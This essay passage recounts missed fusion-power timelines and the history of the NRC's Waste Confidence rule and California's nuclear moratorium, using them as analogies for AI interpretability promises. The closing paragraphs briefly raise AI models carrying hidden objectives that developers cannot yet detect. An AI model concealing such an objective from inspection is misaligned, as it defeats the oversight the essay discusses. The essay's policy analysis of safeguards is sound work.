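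Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC, whose main advantage is stronger magnets. Other things being equal, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power and allows a much smaller machine. In 2021 the company planned to finish SPARC in 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

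The company's next promise, made on its blog in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), is that SPARC will reach *Q* > 1. This would be a major achievement for magnetic fusion, but the claim is about heat, not electricity. The company plans to sell electricity from a larger machine, ARC, in the early 2030s.

Helion, based in Washington State, set an earlier date of 2028 for its first commercial plant. Its machine fires two rings of plasma into each other, and the company hopes to collect electricity directly from the changing magnetic field, avoiding the losses of a steam turbine. In 2021 Helion expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Nobody had demonstrated net electricity from fusion by September 2026, so Helion has at most about two years to do that and start the plant on time.

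These companies can blame funding much less easily than the planners of 1976 could. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) had raised $4 billion by July. But the industry's promise still depends on more funding. *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, puts private funding from 2021 to 2025 at $9.8 billion and reports that companies estimate they need over $77 billion more to reach commercialisation.

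### Contracts and rules before any plant

Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from the plant Helion plans to open in 2028, which is supposed to supply at least 50 megawatts after its first year. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from the first ARC plant, about half its planned output. The Italian energy company Eni signed a contract worth more than $1 billion for power from the same plant.

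Under contracts like these, a buyer generally pays for electricity only when it arrives. Microsoft and Google risk little money on the purchase itself, so the agreements are weak evidence that they expect the plants on time. The contracts matter more to the sellers, who can show investors that they have customers. A buyer could still lose if it counted on fusion and put off arranging another clean supply. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has more at stake, since it is ordering superconducting tape for ARC's magnets before SPARC has run.

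Governments have also acted early. In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover particle accelerators, instead of its stricter rules for fission reactors. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024. Britain's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licences that fission plants need, so environmental and workplace safety regulators oversee them instead.

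The case for lighter rules is reasonable, because a fusion plasma cools and stops when something goes wrong, and can't run away like a chain reaction. But a plant would contain radioactive tritium, and its neutrons would make parts of the structure radioactive. Regulators have had to estimate these hazards from designs. The US commission sensibly asked its staff to report back if a proposed machine posed hazards well beyond those of the designs it had considered. Rules written early can help a company choose a design, and they do little harm if no plant is built.

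The European Commission published its own fusion strategy on December 2, 2026, with a target of 2034. Feore (2026) explains in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* that this is a deadline for having rules, industry and finance ready, and "not a target for generating electricity". The Brussels Times reported the next day, in the headline of *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026), that the EU was "pledging power plants" by 2034. An official who read only that headline would wrongly believe the Commission had set 2034 as the date for fusion electricity.

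The 1976 plan is a better model for a promise about interpretability than Bhabha's forecast, because outsiders can check whether the government supplied the money and, if it did, whether the plant arrived. NIF's definition of ignition similarly let outsiders check the result. Anthropic's 2027 goal has a date but no such definition. Still, a budget and a milestone would help interpretability less than they helped fusion. Physicists can measure the energy a machine releases, and the ZETA team found its mistake within a few months, but a model's hidden problems are much harder to count. Also, when fusion is late, the world continues without a power plant it never had, whereas companies release AI models whether or not anyone has learned to inspect them.

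## Nuclear waste: reactors licensed on a promised repository

American nuclear reactors have produced waste since the 1950s, and the country still has no permanent place to put it. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, wrote into its rules that it was reasonably sure a disposal site would open by 2007–2009. California had taken the opposite approach in 1976, barring new reactors until someone demonstrated a way to dispose of the waste.

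The waste is mainly spent fuel, the uranium rods that a reactor can no longer use efficiently after four to six years. When the rods come out, their radiation can kill a person standing nearby within minutes. Operators cool them in deep pools of water and can later move them into dry casks, large containers of steel and concrete. Judge Sentelle (2012) wrote for a federal appeals court in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that experts agree the permanent solution is a geologic repository. In a repository, deep rock and engineered barriers keep the waste away from people.

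### Why the courts asked about waste

The companies that built the early reactors gave them small pools for spent fuel because they expected to send the fuel away within a few years for reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium. In 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing over fears about the spread of plutonium, and the pools began to fill. Vermont Yankee, whose pool held 600 fuel assemblies, or bundles of rods, would have had to shut in August 1978, and two reactors at Prairie Island in Minnesota, which shared a pool for 198, by the spring of 1979. Both operators asked the NRC for permission to pack the assemblies closer together, which would raise the limits to 2,000 at Vermont Yankee and 687 at Prairie Island.

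Opponents objected that without a repository, the plants could end up storing their waste on site, perhaps indefinitely. They relied partly on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), an appeals court had already faulted the NRC for licensing Vermont Yankee without discussing waste disposal. The Supreme Court later overturned the appeals court's criticism of the NRC's procedures.

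In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that their waste could be safely disposed of. The NRC refused. According to its *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), the agency said that it had "reasonable confidence" in safe disposal and would not continue licensing reactors otherwise. It had not held a hearing to test that confidence.

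In May 1979 the appeals court told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007 to 2009, when the two plants' licences would expire, and, if not, whether the fuel could stay safely at the plants (Leventhal (1979), *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Judge Leventhal accepted that any answer "can never rise above a prediction". He left in force the permissions to store more fuel in the plants' pools, because suspending them would effectively have shut the plants. The environmental group asked the NRC to halt licensing while it worked on its answer, and the chairman declined in a letter that November (NRC (1979)).

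### From 2007 to "when necessary"

The NRC's answer, published in August 1984, became known as the Waste Confidence decision. The agency found reasonable assurance that:

- a geologic repository was technically feasible;
- at least one would be available by 2007 to 2009;
- the waste would be safe until then;
- spent fuel could stay in storage safely for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expired;
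- more storage would be available if plants needed it.

The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution had argued that, given the state of knowledge, nobody could have reasonable assurance of either timely disposal or safe storage. The NRC drew much of its confidence from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, in which Congress set up a repository programme with milestones and funding, but the NRC conceded that a law couldn't resolve technical questions. It called its decision "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and committed to reviewing it at least every five years.

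An accompanying rule gave this prediction legal force. When the NRC licensed a reactor, it no longer had to assess what would happen to the fuel at that site after the licence expired, because it had already settled the question for every plant. Opponents therefore couldn't dispute the promise of a repository when they challenged a particular licence. Licensing in effect depended on confidence in disposal, which the NRC assessed itself.

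| Year of decision | When the NRC expected a repository | Longest wait implied | Safe storage after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | 25 years | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | In the first quarter of the 21st century | 35 years | At least 30 years, now counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 1999 | No change | 26 years | No change |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No limit | At least 60 years |

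The NRC called the new period "more realistic" in a 1989 memo on the first change of date. The Energy Department, which had the job of building the repository, was supposed to start loading waste in 1998. It applied for a licence for a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada in June 2008, and by then its managers expected no shipments before 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The department later decided to withdraw the application, which left the country without a prospective site.

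The NRC's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) explained that the political and social difficulties of choosing a site were beyond the agency's control, and that it was premature to predict a date. This was more candid than giving another date. But it is hard to call a repository late if it is due to open "when necessary", and by extending the period of safe storage from 30 to 60 years, the NRC also postponed when one would be necessary.

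### New York v. NRC

Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision. The NRC replied that the decision didn't license any reactor, so it was not a major federal action requiring a full environmental analysis. On June 8, 2012, the court disagreed because the NRC's decision settled part of every future licence.

The NRC's main mistake concerned how to treat an uncertain promise. Sentelle explained that an agency has to consider both the chance of a harm and its consequences:

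expected harm = probability × damage if it happens.

An agency may leave out the damage from an outcome only if the probability of that outcome is effectively zero, and "reasonable assurance" of a repository doesn't mean that. If it means 90 percent, there is a one-in-ten chance that the fuel stays at the plants, and the NRC had never examined the effects of that outcome. It pointed to an older table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, but that table was also based on the assumption that there would be a repository. Sentelle wrote that the agency apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

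The case for 60 years of storage had similar gaps. The NRC had noted that past leaks from the pools did negligible harm to health in the near term. That is weak evidence about leaks several decades later, and the past leaks might have been harmless by luck. The agency had also studied the likelihood of a pool fire but not its consequences.

The judges shared the challengers' doubts about whether anyone could overcome the political obstacles to a repository, but didn't rule on that question. The NRC lost because it had not considered what would happen if no repository was built, even though nobody had proved that its prediction was wrong.

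### The rule that replaced the promise

On August 7, 2012 the NRC suspended final decisions on any licence that depended on the rule, but its staff kept reviewing applications. The suspension affected 24 applications, including 12 for new reactors and eight for renewing reactor licences (World Nuclear News, *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage*). When the suspension was about to end two years later, only the renewals for the Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania and for a fuel store at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland were awaiting a final decision, so it probably delayed few projects by much. The new Continued Storage rule took effect on October 20, 2014, and the NRC renewed Limerick's licence the next day (Dillon 2014, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*).

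The NRC had dropped its 1984 findings and instead analysed what would happen if a repository opened within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life, within 160 years, or never. It still considered the shortest wait the most likely, and the Energy Department was planning for a repository by 2048. But the rule no longer depended on that forecast. Even with no repository, the NRC expected most environmental effects at the plants to be small. The main exception was damage to historic and cultural sites, which could be large if workers had to dig there to rebuild the storage facilities.

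This answered the court's question about failure, and the NRC no longer had to predict when a repository would open. But it now had to assume that competent institutions would last indefinitely. If a repository never opens, workers must replace the casks and storage facilities about once a century, and regulators must keep supervising them. Spent fuel remains radioactive for thousands of years. Over 10,000 years, workers would have to replace the casks and facilities about 100 times, without a government ever collapsing or losing interest.

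States and environmental groups, supported by California's energy commission, sued again, arguing among other things that the NRC had relied on unreasonable assumptions and miscalculated the effects of storage. The same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the rule in *State of New York v. NRC* (2016), and Sentelle again wrote the opinion. The judges found that the agency's decision was not arbitrary, which is a much weaker conclusion than that its assumptions will prove correct.

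The first quarter of the century has ended without a repository. In 2026 the NRC's website still presented the 2014 rule as the outcome of the proceeding. In February that year, the agency dropped a rule on repository security that it had first proposed in 2007, citing a change in priorities among other reasons (Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026)).

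In July the NRC proposed to limit its environmental reviews to effects it has the authority to regulate, which are mainly radiological (*Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*). Fourteen state attorneys general and a Texas county objected in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) that this would make the reviews less thorough and give the public fewer chances to take part. The NRC would presumably still have to consider leaks and fires involving spent fuel, because their effects are radiological, but the reviews might no longer cover damage to historic sites.

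### California asks for a demonstration first

California's 1976 law bars the state's energy commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it finds that a technology for permanently disposing of nuclear waste has been demonstrated and that the federal government has approved it. The state legislature can overrule this finding. Fifty years later, the country has no approved repository, so the condition is still unmet.

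Two utilities sued, arguing that the law intruded on federal control of nuclear safety. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that states may not regulate nuclear safety, and said that a ban based on safety would be invalid. But states may decide whether a power plant makes economic sense, and California said its reasons were economic. A committee of its legislature had described a "clog" in the fuel cycle. If the waste had nowhere to go, storage could become unpredictably expensive, or reactors might have to shut down. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to look for the state's true motive. They saw no conflict with the NRC's decisions, because NRC approval meant that a plant was safe to build, not that it was a sensible investment.

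While the case was pending, some members of Congress tried to meet California's condition through legislation. In 1982 the Senate adopted an amendment to the Nuclear Waste Policy Act stating that the act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The amendment would have let a plan to build a repository count as a demonstration that disposal worked, but the House left it out and it did not become law.

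### What the two rules changed

The rules made little difference to construction. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites a New York Times headline from a few days after the Supreme Court's decision, "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban". The Heritage Foundation's *Obama Administration*, which criticizes the government's nuclear policy, describes the NRC's link between waste and licensing as "all but irrelevant" for 30 years, because no utility wanted to build new reactors.

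Assumptions about waste mattered much more for reactors that already had permission. Some 90 licences and construction permits issued since 1974 were in legal doubt until the Supreme Court upheld the NRC's table of fuel-cycle effects in 1983, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983). California's ban didn't apply to existing plants. Diablo Canyon, the last one operating in the state, was due to close in 2024 and 2025, but the legislature extended its life in 2022, and in April 2026 the NRC renewed its licences until 2044 and 2045. California may therefore let an old plant produce waste for 20 extra years while barring new reactors because there is no way to dispose of their waste. Diablo Canyon is hard to close because it supplies about 9 percent of the electricity generated in the state.

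Neither rule produced a repository. The NRC's rule reduced the pressure for one, because utilities could get licences no matter how slowly the Energy Department worked. California's rule gave nuclear companies a reason to want a repository, but only the federal government could provide it. Strict conditions can also encourage obstruction, because anyone who dislikes a technology has a reason to prevent the demonstration that would permit it. When utilities began applying for new reactors in 2007, opponents could hope to stop them by stopping Yucca Mountain, as the Heritage Foundation complained.

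Electricity customers and taxpayers paid for much of the delay. For about three decades, customers of nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards disposal. The Energy Department had signed contracts to begin collecting spent fuel by January 31, 1998. When it didn't, the utilities sued for the cost of continuing to store the fuel, and the federal government has since paid them billions of dollars in damages. The money comes from general taxation, not the department's budget, which may be one reason the damages haven't made the department act faster.

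People living near the plants bear whatever risk remains. At Haddam Neck in Connecticut, the owners have finished dismantling the reactor, but its fuel is still there. California's rule put the burden of waiting on companies that might have built reactors in the state and on customers who might have used their power. The size of that burden is unknown, and it may be small if nobody would have built the reactors anyway.

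### Whether the NRC was right to keep licensing

The NRC's fallback, keeping spent fuel in storage, has worked so far. The agency's 1984 decision relied on its conclusion that fuel could stay safely in storage as well as on a future repository. Dry casks are massive and need no pumps to keep the fuel cool, and by 2014 the NRC knew of no problem that cast doubt on their continued use. The pools have a worse record, since several leaks had contaminated groundwater, but the agency judged the danger to public health to be small.

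Stopping the reactors would probably have led utilities to burn more coal and gas. Even the judges who doubted the NRC's assurances in 1979 were unwilling to shut two plants over them. The NRC may have been right about the engineering. It reported in 2014 that decades of research had revealed no insurmountable technical obstacle to a repository, and that public acceptance was a large part of the difficulty.

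The case against the NRC is that no setback ever seemed to reduce its confidence enough to affect a licence. In 1977 it said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence in disposal. It then postponed the date by which it expected a repository, later stopped giving a date, and saw the only candidate site fall through, but it suspended final licensing decisions only after losing in court. It also reviewed its confidence less often, lengthening the interval from five years to ten in 1990, and by 2014 it had no schedule for the next review.

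For 28 years the NRC also avoided asking what would happen if a repository never opened. After the court required an answer, the NRC produced one in about two years, and it was mostly reassuring. Keeping the reactors running was easier to justify than the NRC's stated reason for doing so, which was that a repository would open. The NRC could have done a version of the court-ordered analysis in 1984, and the public could then have debated that instead of predictions about the next century's politics.

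AI developers are also using a technology while they wait for a safeguard, and a company that writes its own conditions for release can revise them as easily as the NRC revised its date. Developers could borrow a useful exercise from the 2014 analysis by assuming that reliable interpretability never arrives and asking whether their other safeguards would be enough. But the NRC's fallback worked largely because inspectors can measure the radiation outside a cask and workers can repack the fuel if the cask deteriorates. Nobody can yet check a model for a hidden objective with similar confidence, and a developer can't recover copies of a model once outsiders have them. Models are also becoming more capable while developers wait for a way to inspect them, unlike spent fuel, which becomes less radioactive in storage.
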